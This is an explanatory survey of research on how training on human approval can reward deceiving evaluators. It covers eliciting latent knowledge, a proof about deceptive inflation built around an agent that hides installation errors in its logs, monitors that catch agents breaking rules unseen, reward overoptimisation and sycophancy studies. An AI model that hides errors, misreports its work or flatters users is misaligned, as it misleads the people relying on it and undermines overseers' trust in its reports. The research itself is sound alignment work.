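The simplest approach is to add a second output to the predictor, called the *reporter*, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The reporter can use everything the predictor has computed. Developers can train it only on easy cases, in which a weak AI system operates the vault, people understand everything that happens, and any tampering is obvious. Nobody knows the right answers in the hard cases, so developers hope that a reporter that answers correctly in easy cases will also do so in hard ones.

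Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, but they describe two reporters that would both pass the training.

The *direct translator* restates the predictor's picture of the world in human terms. In their example, the predictor records what is at each point in space, whereas a person thinks of places such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks which of these places contains it.

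The *human simulator* takes only the video and the actions from the predictor. It works out what a person who saw them would believe and gives that as its answer.

| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber took it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
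| A robber took it and faked the picture undetectably | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contains cases like the top two rows, where both reporters give the same answers. Training measures a reporter's error against the answers people supplied, so the two have exactly the same error, and more data of the same kind will not distinguish them. If training produces the human simulator, asking the reporter about tampering is no better than looking at the video, and the search can again win approval by fooling the camera.

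Labelling mistakes make the problem worse. Suppose a thousand training cases include one in which subtle tampering fooled the person who labelled it. The human simulator makes the same mistake and matches all thousand labels. The direct translator matches 999, so training favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues leave such mistakes aside for most of the report to show that the problem exists even with perfect labels.

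Unlike the policy behind the hovering hand, the human simulator contains a model of what people would believe. But it is a procedure for answering questions that happens to fit the labels, and it doesn't need a goal or any awareness that people are grading it. It therefore illustrates the weaker prediction, though its model of human beliefs is also one ingredient of the stronger prediction. Ajeya Cotra, the report's second author, defended the stronger prediction in an essay the following year.

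### Remedies and counterexamples

The Alignment Research Center ran a contest for solutions in January and February 2022. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 of which won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. To win, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample the organisation had already listed. The announcement also gives new counterexamples to the main families of proposals.

One prize-winning idea, from Sam Marks, relies on the fact that the human simulator's answer can change abruptly. Suppose a robber raises a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the untouched room. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt, and the time halves with each further attempt. By the tenth, it takes about two thousandths of a second and falls between two frames of the video. The room hardly differs between the ninth and tenth attempts, so the direct translator gives nearly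 the same answer for both. The human simulator's answer changes from "gone" on the ninth attempt, when a person could still spot the screen, to "safe" on the tenth. Training could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world has changed only a little.

Measuring how much the world has changed is difficult. Developers cannot directly observe the state of the vault, so they would have to compare the predictor's internal states. The Alignment Research Center points out that these may not change smoothly. For example, a predictor might represent the world as a list of sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely alters the list, but it can change the description of the diamond from safe to stolen. With such a predictor, the penalty would fall heavily on the direct translator and could favour the human simulator.

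Another group of proposals uses the table's top and bottom rows, where the video is the same but the truth differs. The direct translator gives different answers in the two cases, while the human simulator gives the same one. Training could therefore reward reporters whose answers depend on the predictor's internal state even when the video stays the same. But a bad reporter can also earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary without being any more truthful.

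### What a worst-case argument can establish

These counterexamples show that a method could fail but give little evidence of how often it would. Christiano and colleagues write that it is "not obvious" which of the two reporters training would produce. They are looking for a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method that has a single coherent way to fail.

Their main example assumes that the predictor and the person both reason with a *Bayes net*, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Given the values of some variables, such as the first part of the video and the actions, one can calculate probabilities for the rest. Real neural networks don't work this neatly, but Christiano and colleagues argue that a realistic predictor would probably reason this way some of the time, and that it would be odd for a training method to succeed with a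 messy predictor and fail with a tidy one. This is a persuasive reason to study the simple case first, but not a basis for estimating the risk in a real system.

A commenter on the contest objected that unless researchers commit to some claim about how the AI system is built, anyone can dismiss any solution by imagining a system built differently. The continuity proposal, for example, failed because a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, but developers could inspect the predictor they actually have and perhaps rule this out. The worst-case approach deliberately avoids relying on such evidence so that its conclusions would still hold for systems nobody has built yet.

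The problem also rests on the optimistic assumption, stated in the contest announcement *Prizes for ELK proposals*, that the predictor's model and the human's reflect the same underlying reality, so some translation between them exists. This is easy to accept for a stolen diamond, but less certain for a predictor whose concepts have no human counterpart. Even an honest reporter might then have no good answer.

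In the 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards solving the problem or towards clearly understanding why it is hard. The contest contributed mainly to that understanding.

Others have studied the question in existing models. EleutherAI's project page, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, notes that the most common way to investigate what a model has learned is to ask it in some form. For a language model trained with RLHF, this raises the problem of the two reporters, because a model that reproduced human judgement, errors included, would have scored at least as well in training as one that told the truth.

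## A proof for evaluators who see only part of what happens, 2024

The standard theory of RLHF assumes that the evaluator sees everything. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) changed only that assumption, so that people train a system on behaviour they can only partly see. They proved that if training then produces a policy worse than the best available, that policy either makes people overrate it more than they would the best one, or sacrifices quality so that people underrate it less.

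### What training maximises

Let $s$ be everything that happens in one attempt at a task, and let the *return* $G(s)$ be a number measuring the attempt's true quality. The policy sees the full situation as it acts, but the evaluator sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a video or a log file. Different attempts may produce the same observation.

The evaluator knows that the view is incomplete and guesses at the rest. After seeing an observation, they hold a belief $B$, which gives a probability to each attempt $s'$ that could lie behind it. They rate the observation by its average return under that belief:

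$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s').$$

The evaluator chooses between two observations according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with these believed returns in place of the true ones. But the learning algorithm treats each choice as a judgment of what actually happened. Given unlimited comparisons, it therefore recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant that doesn't affect training. The reward model then predicts the evaluator's choices perfectly, so any remaining problems come from the evaluator's errors.

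Reinforcement learning looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average of this quantity over its attempts, while people want the highest average of the true return:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}[G_{\text{obs}}(s)], \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}[G(s)].$$

$J$ weights each possible outcome by how often it happens, while $J_{\text{obs}}$ weights it by how strongly the evaluators believe it happened. Lang and colleagues point out that direct preference optimization, a popular alternative that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

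### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An evaluator can rate an attempt too high or too low. The *overestimation error* is $E^+(s) = \max(0, G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s))$, and the *underestimation error* is $E^-(s) = \max(0, G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$. A bar over either symbol means the average over a policy's attempts. Lang and colleagues use these averages to compare a policy $\pi$ with a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

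*Deceptive inflation* means that the policy looks better than the reference and people overrate it more:

$$\bar{E}^+(\pi) > \bar{E}^+(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

*Overjustification* means that people underrate the policy less, but it does worse in reality:

$$\bar{E}^-(\pi) < \bar{E}^-(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

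The paper illustrates overjustification with a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan. If the student spends the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser learns more about it, but they accomplish less in the meeting.

Neither definition mentions intent, so the result concerns the weaker prediction.

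The theorem compares a truly optimal policy $\pi^*$ with a policy $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ that is optimal for $J_{\text{obs}}$. If the state of the world fully determines what the evaluator sees, and neither policy is optimal by the other's measure, then $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$.

The proof takes a few lines. For every attempt, $G_{\text{obs}} - G = E^+ - E^-$, because at most one of the two errors is above zero. Averaging over a policy's attempts gives

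$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi).$$

Switching from $\pi^*$ to $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the left-hand side rises. The right-hand side can rise only if $\bar{E}^+$ rises or $\bar{E}^-$ falls. If $\bar{E}^+$ rises, the switch is deceptive inflation, because $J_{\text{obs}}$ also rises. If $\bar{E}^-$ falls, the switch is overjustification, because $J$ also falls.

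The result mostly classifies the ways in which training can go wrong. It doesn't estimate how often the two optimal policies differ or how much quality people lose when they do. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result quantitatively. An inferior policy can get the highest observed return only if its evaluation error, $J_{\text{obs}} - J$, exceeds the best policy's by at least the difference in their true returns, so a large loss requires a large evaluation error.

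### A hidden error message

In the paper's main example, an agent installs drivers for a graphics card. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. The evaluator sees only the log. The agent can change the CUDA command to discard error messages, so the log shows no errors if the installation fails.

The drivers are worth 1 point and a successful CUDA installation adds 10. A failure subtracts 5, and hiding it subtracts a further $r$, because people dislike having errors concealed. If $r = 1$ and the chance of success is 50%, attempting the installation with ordinary logging has a true average return of $1 + 5 - 2.5 = 3.5$. Attempting it with errors hidden has a true average return of $1 + 5 - 3 = 3$, so the agent should log its errors.

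A log may show that the drivers were installed but contain nothing about CUDA. Either the agent stopped there, for a return of 1, or it failed to install CUDA and hid the error, for a return of −5. An evaluator who finds the two equally likely rates this log at −2, while a log with a visible failure gets its true value of −4. Hiding the error therefore gains 2 points whenever the installation fails. The policy that hides errors has an observed return of 4.5, compared with 3.5 for the honest policy, so training will favour hiding. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation error of 1.5, compared with none for the honest policy.

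More suspicion helps in this case, but honest logging wins only if the evaluator's probability that a silent log conceals a failure is above $5/(5+r)$, which is 83% here.

An evaluator's suspicion can also make the agent do worse. Suppose the installation has only a 10% chance of success. The agent should then stop after the drivers, for a return of 1, because attempting the installation has an average return of −2.5. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure rates the silent log at −4.4. The agent therefore gets a better rating through overjustification, which here means attempting an installation that will probably fail, with full logging, to show that it is hiding nothing.

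However suspicious evaluators are of a silent log, training won't produce an agent that stops when the chance of success is above zero but below one in three. An agent that tries to install CUDA with errors hidden leaves the same silent log as one that stops, unless the installation succeeds, in which case its log looks much better. Hiding errors therefore looks better on average than stopping.

In another of the paper's examples, an episode sometimes begins in a bad state that the policy did not cause and that looks the same as a harmless one. The policy learns to skip a rewarding step because taking it would reveal how the episode began.

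Lang and colleagues also simulated the CUDA example, using a program as the evaluator. The learned policy switched from hiding errors to logging them at exactly the level of suspicion the formula predicts. The simulation checks the algebra but doesn't show that real evaluators hold such beliefs.

### The blocked view in numbers

The same quantities can model the robot hand that only appeared to grasp. The numbers below are invented for illustration and don't come from OpenAI or Lang and colleagues.

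An honest gripper grasps the ball in 60% of its attempts and visibly misses in the rest. A hand that blocks the view never grasps the ball but always appears to. A real grasp is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. Evaluators can't distinguish a real grasp from a blocked view, and they think an apparent grasp has a 90% probability of being real.

| Policy | True success | Approval, views look alike | Approval with a depth cue |
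|---|---|---|---|
| Honest gripper | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Blocking hand | 0 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The honest gripper looks successful 60% of the time, and evaluators believe 90% of those apparent successes, so its approval is $0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$. The blocking hand never succeeds but looks successful every time, so its approval is 0.90. Training on approval will therefore select the blocking hand.

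Making the evaluators more sceptical does not help. If they give an apparent grasp probability $b$ of being real, approval is $0.6b$ for the gripper and $b$ for the blocking hand, so the blocking hand gets more approval for every $b$ above zero. Because it never visibly fails, it would outscore any gripper with a success rate below 100%, even if none of its clips looked better than a real grasp.

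A depth cue, like OpenAI's white lines, works differently because it helps the evaluator tell the two views apart. Suppose it cuts belief in the blocked view to 0.05 and leaves belief in a real grasp at 0.9. The honest gripper then has an approval of 0.54, compared with 0.05 for the blocking hand. A much weaker cue would also work, as long as it cut belief in the blocked view below 0.54. That threshold depends on how often the honest gripper succeeds. Early in training, a gripper that succeeded in only 5% of its attempts would have an approval of 0.045, slightly less than the blocking hand's 0.05.

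In this model, the blocking hand meets the definitions of both deceptive inflation and overjustification, although it justifies nothing. It exhibits deceptive inflation because its overestimation error is 0.90, while the honest gripper's is zero. It counts as overjustification because its underestimation error and true return are both lower than the honest gripper's. Evaluators underrate the honest gripper's real grasps by 0.06 on average, but they cannot underrate a hand that never succeeds. The same thing happens in one of the paper's own simulations, where an agent skips an installation and evaluators assume that the installation succeeded quietly. A finding of overjustification is therefore not enough to show that a policy went out of its way to inform anyone.

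### How much depends on the premises

In this theory, the evaluators' beliefs stay fixed whatever the policy does. Lang and colleagues prove that the problem disappears, with $J_{\text{obs}}$ equal to $J$, if evaluators know exactly which policy they are watching and reason perfectly about it. Evaluators who knew they were watching the blocking hand, for example, would give its apparent grasps no credit. But evaluators who knew the policy that well would have little need to watch it, and Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic.

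More plausibly, evaluators learn how often apparent grasps are real, but don't know which policy produced a given clip. In the invented example, if half the clips came from each policy, 37.5% of apparent grasps would be real. Evaluators who knew this would approve of the honest gripper at a rate of 0.225 and of the blocking hand at 0.375. The blocking hand would still get more approval, even though the evaluators' belief is correct on average. As the blocking hand became more common, their estimate of the share of apparent grasps that are real would fall towards zero, but it would stay ahead as long as any real grasps remained. To rank the honest gripper above the blocking hand, evaluators need a way to tell the two apart.

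Dandekar (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, reports a human study in which people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities significantly affected their preferences, and simple interventions could shift those beliefs. This supports including beliefs in the model and counts against treating them as constant. But even if a developer can shift these beliefs, they may not accurately track the policy.

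Lang and colleagues also assume that evaluators choose by the Bradley–Terry formula. They accept that real people don't choose this way, but regard the assumption as optimistic. They also show that in some situations no other way of choosing would help. In their example, the best action and a bad action usually lead to results that look identical, but the best action occasionally misfires visibly. If evaluators rate the shared appearance highly, training picks the bad action, which produces it more reliably. If they rate it poorly, training picks a third action, so no rating leads to the best one. The earlier example of the blocking hand and the honest gripper has nearly the same structure.

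The theorem also assumes unlimited comparisons and a fully optimised policy. Part of the proof needs less, because it applies to any two policies where one looks better but is worse, so the classification also holds for a half-trained policy. Full optimisation adds the guarantee that training ends at the policy with the highest observed return. Approval and true quality can rise together for a while, as when a flailing robot learns to grasp, and training may stop before they separate. For language models, the usual penalty for drifting from the original model also limits how far training optimises for approval.

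Finally, training has to find the misleading behaviour. This is easy in the CUDA example, where the agent has only six sensible plans and two of them hide errors. But a policy that never tries blocking the camera earns no reward for it, even if blocking would have the highest observed return. The theory doesn't cover this search, though it was presumably easy for the robot hand.

Lang and colleagues assume that what evaluators see depends only on the state of the world, and leave out systems that report on their own work. They mention an AI system that manages someone's assets and tells them the value is rising when it is not. This exclusion matters particularly for language models, because a system that writes its own reports has more control over what the evaluator sees than a robot that can only stand in front of a camera.

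### Correcting for what evaluators believe

The learning algorithm goes wrong because it treats the evaluator's judgement of what they think happened as a judgement of what did happen. Lang and colleagues therefore consider giving the algorithm a model of the evaluator's beliefs. It could then look for true returns that, averaged over the possible events according to those beliefs, would explain the evaluator's choices.

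Sometimes many different returns explain the evaluator's choices equally well. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent discarded error messages. Both kinds of success have a true return of 10. If the evaluator thinks the two are equally likely, its choices depend only on their average return, so values of 0 and 20 fit as well as 10 and 10. An algorithm that assigned 20 to success with error messages discarded and 0 to the other kind would train the agent to discard them, even with a perfect model of the evaluator.

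Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the *ambiguity* and write it as $\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \boldsymbol{\Gamma}$. The set $\ker \mathbf{B}$ contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever they observe, and $\operatorname{im} \boldsymbol{\Gamma}$ contains the changes that could come from assigning rewards to individual states. If the two sets share only the zero change, the feedback determines the true return up to a constant.

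This does happen in their second example, in which an agent installs the programming language Python and then, optionally, a package called NumPy. A successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so it looks the same as stopping after Python. But the evaluator has no doubt about other logs, and these determine the value of stopping. The value of a silent success can then be found by subtraction.

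In simulations of four settings from the two examples, standard RLHF missed the best policy every time, while the version that models the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, since ambiguity should have remained in that setting under their theory. They also prove that where there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return. Where ambiguity remains, some returns that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than ignoring the evaluator's limited view.

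The greater obstacle is finding out what evaluators believe. Beliefs differ from person to person, and nobody looking at a log assigns probabilities to every possible state of the computer. Lang and colleagues suggest two other approaches. Developers could pay for evaluators to see everything in some comparisons and combine these with cheaper comparisons in which they see only part. Or evaluators could question the policy about what they can't see, which leads back to the unsolved problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

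Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, try to make beliefs easier to model. Their evaluator thinks in *features*, such as "the hand is holding the ball", and believes each is present to some degree. In the robot hand example, if a developer knows that the evaluator approved of a clip because they believed the ball was in the hand, training can credit the approval to grasping rather than hovering. They also show that an inexact model of beliefs is enough if it can represent every return and every pattern of feedback that the evaluator's true beliefs allow, and if the feedback leaves no ambiguity within the model. They propose building such models from the internal representations of large pretrained AI models. The work is entirely theoretical, and it requires a way to tell whether a clip really contains a grasp, which is simple in a simulator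 but is the original difficulty in the vault.

Evaluators who see everything that happens during an interaction must still guess its consequences. *RLHS* (2025) separates this problem, misprediction, from the partial observation that Lang and colleagues study. Someone may see all of an assistant's advice, approve of it, and find out only after acting on it that it was bad.

Li and colleagues object that beliefs written down by hand do not carry over to open-ended tasks in ordinary language. They leave beliefs out and train a second model, a monitor, to search the full record of the agent's behaviour for deception. A third model checks each reported deception against the record, and the agent loses reward for any that it confirms. In the invented robot example, an average penalty of more than 0.36 on the blocking hand would give the honest gripper the higher average reward.

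The researchers tested this on small language models. In a question-answering task with a forbidden shortcut to the answers, agents trained only on final results learned to use the shortcut routinely, and some presented the answers as the result of an ordinary search. A fixed monitor reduced the rule-breaking at first, but the rule-breaking returned as agents found wording that the monitor missed. Training the monitor alongside the agent largely prevented this. The experiments show that rewarding visible results can teach a language model to break rules out of sight, although the researchers had built the shortcut into the task and the reward did not come from human evaluators.

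The monitor works because it can read what the evaluator does not see. It suits software agents because a developer can record their commands. It would not protect the diamond in the vault from a robber who left no trace in any record.

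## Copied summaries and agreeable answers: language models, 2019 to 2023

Evaluators often can't tell whether a language model's answer is true just by reading it. Checking it requires reading a source or looking up facts, which takes longer. OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019, in early experiments with RLHF on language models.

### Summaries that copy

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Contractors saw four summaries at a time and picked the best. The main models learned from 60,000 of these choices.

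Contractors preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but the models were mostly copying. They took whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. A program that only copied the first three sentences beat the trained models on 55% of the posts and 60% of the articles.

Part of the explanation is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. The instructions told contractors to mark down summaries containing information that wasn't in the text, and didn't mention copying. GPT-2 sometimes copied before this training, and its copied sentences were accurate, so training reinforced the habit. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind themselves and counted those that made only statements the source supported:

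| Training | Accurate, Reddit posts | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Imitation of human-written summaries | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Imitation, then RLHF | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| RLHF only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The models in the third row copied far less (6% and 30% of the time), and RLHF barely improved their accuracy.

Contractors preferred copied sentences to summaries that people had written, and accuracy doesn't explain why. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some contractors were using a shortcut. A contractor can check a copied sentence just by finding it in the source, whereas checking a paraphrase requires understanding the source and comparing the two. Contractors who mainly look for copying can therefore work quickly and will rarely approve a false statement, but they will also approve sentences that are true and unimportant,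 and give no credit for a good paraphrase. A reward model trained on such choices will reward copying. The team was collecting choices continuously during training, which made quality control difficult, and they failed to catch the problem.

The agreement figures fit this account. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, contractors agreed with each other 46% of the time but with the researchers only 38%. Guessing would give 25%. When picking the most cheerful continuation of a story, they agreed with the researchers slightly more often than with each other. This suggests that the contractors shared a standard for summaries that the researchers didn't, although each task had only 100 comparisons.

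This is a mild evaluator error. The contractors gave credit for the wrong thing, but a copied sentence didn't give them a false belief about the post.

Some of the earlier labellers' preferences may also have been right. The follow-up project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), supervised its labellers much more closely, with training, regular feedback and a shared chat room. When choosing between two summaries, these labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. They still preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked, because the human-written news summaries weren't very good.

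For Reddit posts, however, the new labellers rated copied text poorly, whereas the 2019 contractors had preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary for 97% of posts. Stiennon and colleagues had filtered out low-quality posts and summaries, which may explain part of the change, but such a large reversal suggests that the earlier contractors had also judged badly.

### When the reward keeps rising and people stop agreeing

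With better labelling, RLHF worked well. Labellers preferred summaries from an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model about ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

Stiennon and colleagues then tested how far they could push the policy towards a high score. They trained it on the reward

$$R(y) = r(y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

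where $r(y)$ is the reward model's score for summary $y$, $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy writes it, and $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the original model would have written it. The second term is the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, and $\beta$ sets its strength. In the main runs $\beta$ was 0.05, so a summary that training had made a thousand times more probable lost $0.05 \times 6.9$, or about 0.35 points.

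The researchers trained a series of policies with different values of $\beta$, using an earlier version of the reward model, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the predicted preference kept rising while the labellers' actual preference fell. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences.

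The most heavily optimised summaries were bizarre. One described a landlord who "stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair" and ended with "pls halp". Summaries of posts about a roommate, a lost job and a gymnastics hobby used nearly the same phrases.

This is reward-model error, because human approval fell when the labellers could see that the summaries were bad. If the policy had fooled the labellers too, predicted and actual approval would have risen together, and the experiment would have looked like a success. A gap between the two can therefore reveal reward-model error but not evaluator error. Detecting evaluator error requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the same people.

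The reward model also had a subtler flaw, a bias towards longer summaries. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

### Agreeing with the user

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) tested models for sycophancy using multiple-choice questions about politics, philosophy and research on language processing. Before each question, an imaginary user gave a self-introduction that revealed their view. A model that wasn't sycophantic would give the same answer whoever was asking.

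Perez and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to repeat the user's view back. They found this sycophancy in models trained with RLHF, but also in pretrained models that had received no human feedback. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), a later test did not reproduce the latter finding in OpenAI's pretrained models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, concludes that the effect of model size varies with the setting and is hard to isolate because models also differ in family and preference data.

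Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested more realistic conversations with five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

In one test, the user asked for comments on a poem, an argument or a solution to a maths problem. The assistants were more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it. For example, when given an argument for the true claim that the sun looks white from space, Claude 2 praised the reasoning if the user liked the argument and found a "flawed premise" if the user disliked it.

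In another test, the user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 changed its answer on 32% of questions and Claude 1.3 on 86%. According to Sharma and colleagues, Claude 1.3 admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions, usually without having made one. Some deference to a user who objects is reasonable, but the assistants changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

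Even when the user said they were "really not sure" about the wrong answer they suggested, the assistants' accuracy fell by up to 27%, with LLaMA 2 affected most and GPT-4 least. The assistants also repeated users' mistakes that they could have corrected. If a user attributed John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath, an assistant that could identify Donne as the author often analysed the poem as Plath's.

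All five assistants had been trained on human feedback, so these tests show that sycophancy was common but can't show that the feedback caused it.

### How a slight preference can become a habit

To investigate the cause, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic had used to train reward models. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's views. They then fitted the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in reward written as a sum over features:

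$$R_A - R_B = \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i.$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much people favoured that feature, other things being equal. This simple model predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, almost as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. People also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

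Reinforcement learning can amplify even a six-point advantage. Ziegler and colleagues give the best possible policy under a drift penalty as $\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. An answer that wins 56% of comparisons has a reward lead of $\ln(0.56/0.44)$, or 0.24. If $\beta$ is 0.05, as in the summarisation project, training multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^{0.24/0.05}$, or about 120. A model that agreed with the user 10% of the time before training would then agree 93% of the time.

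This calculation combines numbers from different projects and assumes that training reaches the optimum, which it usually doesn't. It also leaves out the reward for truthfulness. If disagreeing is more truthful, and people value truthfulness as much as agreement, the two effects cancel.

The experiments gave similarly mixed results. Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers from a model and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. This made two of three kinds of sycophancy less common. But during Claude 2's actual reinforcement learning, the model gave biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. It was already somewhat sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed.

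They also added a request for honest answers to the start of each conversation before the reward model scored it. The highest-scoring answers were then consistently less sycophantic. The reward model could evidently detect many sycophantic answers, but it didn't penalise them enough without the request.

### Convincing wrong answers

Sharma and colleagues also measured how often a persuasive falsehood is preferred to a correction. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by how likely Claude 2 was to call them true. The hardest level included the claim that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. They acknowledge that some of the misconceptions may be true. A user stated each misconception and asked for a comment.

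Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive wrong answer above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. This comparison makes the reward model look a little worse than it was, because the bare corrections were also unhelpful. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the wrong answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the wrong answer scored higher 45% of the time.

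Five crowd workers compared each wrong answer with an explained correction, without looking anything up. They tended to prefer the correction but became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, so more feedback from similar workers would not fully correct the reward model. The workers also had an advantage over many users, because the misconceptions were somebody else's and they had no stake in them.

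The researchers prompted a model to "deceive and fool humans", generated 4,096 answers to each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, so the wrong answers in this study did not arise from ordinary training. The results show that people sometimes fall for text written to fool them, but not that RLHF teaches models to write such text. Wen and colleagues tested that directly the following year.

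A final experiment measured how selection by the reward model affects such text. The deliberately misleading model again wrote 4,096 answers per misconception, some of them truthful despite the prompt. A judge that picked a truthful answer whenever there was one still chose misleading answers for about 25% of the hardest misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model chose misleading answers for about 75%. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model scored a misleading answer higher than an available truthful one.

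### Evidence that RLHF makes models more truthful

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported contrary results in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT by training it to imitate good answers written by about 40 contractors, then applying RLHF with the contractors' rankings of its outputs.

In 85% of comparisons, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of the equally large GPT-3, and there were real improvements. On tasks such as summarising a document, where the answer should contain only what the document contains, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

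These comparisons are with the original GPT-3, which had neither imitated the contractors' answers nor gone through reinforcement learning. They show that the whole procedure helped, but not how much of the improvement came from training on approval.

Even if much of it did, that would not contradict the findings on sycophancy. Human choices reward both truth and agreement, and training can strengthen either one depending on the situation. A request to summarize a document usually contains no opinion to agree with, and an evaluator can check the summary against the document, so summaries with invented facts lose comparisons. When a user states a view, truth and agreement conflict only if the view is wrong, and the outcome then depends on whether the evaluator notices the error.

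A model can therefore become more truthful on average while also becoming more inclined to endorse its users' mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT can still "fail to detect instructions with false premises".

Pretrained models also had low accuracy to begin with. Only 6 of 30 GPT-2 summaries were accurate, and evaluators need only a rough sense of what is true to help improve on that. Evaluator error matters more once the obvious mistakes are gone and only those that people miss remain.

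### Sycophancy in the models of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was sycophantic, and tests still find a lot of sycophancy in other models. The ELEPHANT benchmark measures *social sycophancy*, or how far models protect a user's self-image. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* summarises results in which 11 models did this more than people did, by an average of 45 percentage points. When given a moral conflict, the models sided with whichever party was asking in 48% of cases.

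Researchers now disagree more about the cause. The most direct evidence comes from open models, whose developers release versions from successive stages of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares these versions on several benchmarks, including the questions from Perez and colleagues. On those questions, the final model was more sycophantic than the pretrained one in every family. But for OLMo 3, training on preferences increased sycophancy by only 2.2 percentage points, compared with 8.0 from imitating example answers and 11.7 from the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

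This is a problem for the view that approval is the main cause, since verifiable rewards are supposed to come from automatic checks. Results on the other benchmarks varied, but preference training didn't account for most of the sycophancy on any of them. On ELEPHANT, for instance, two kinds of sycophancy jumped when models began imitating example answers, and a third was already present after pretraining.

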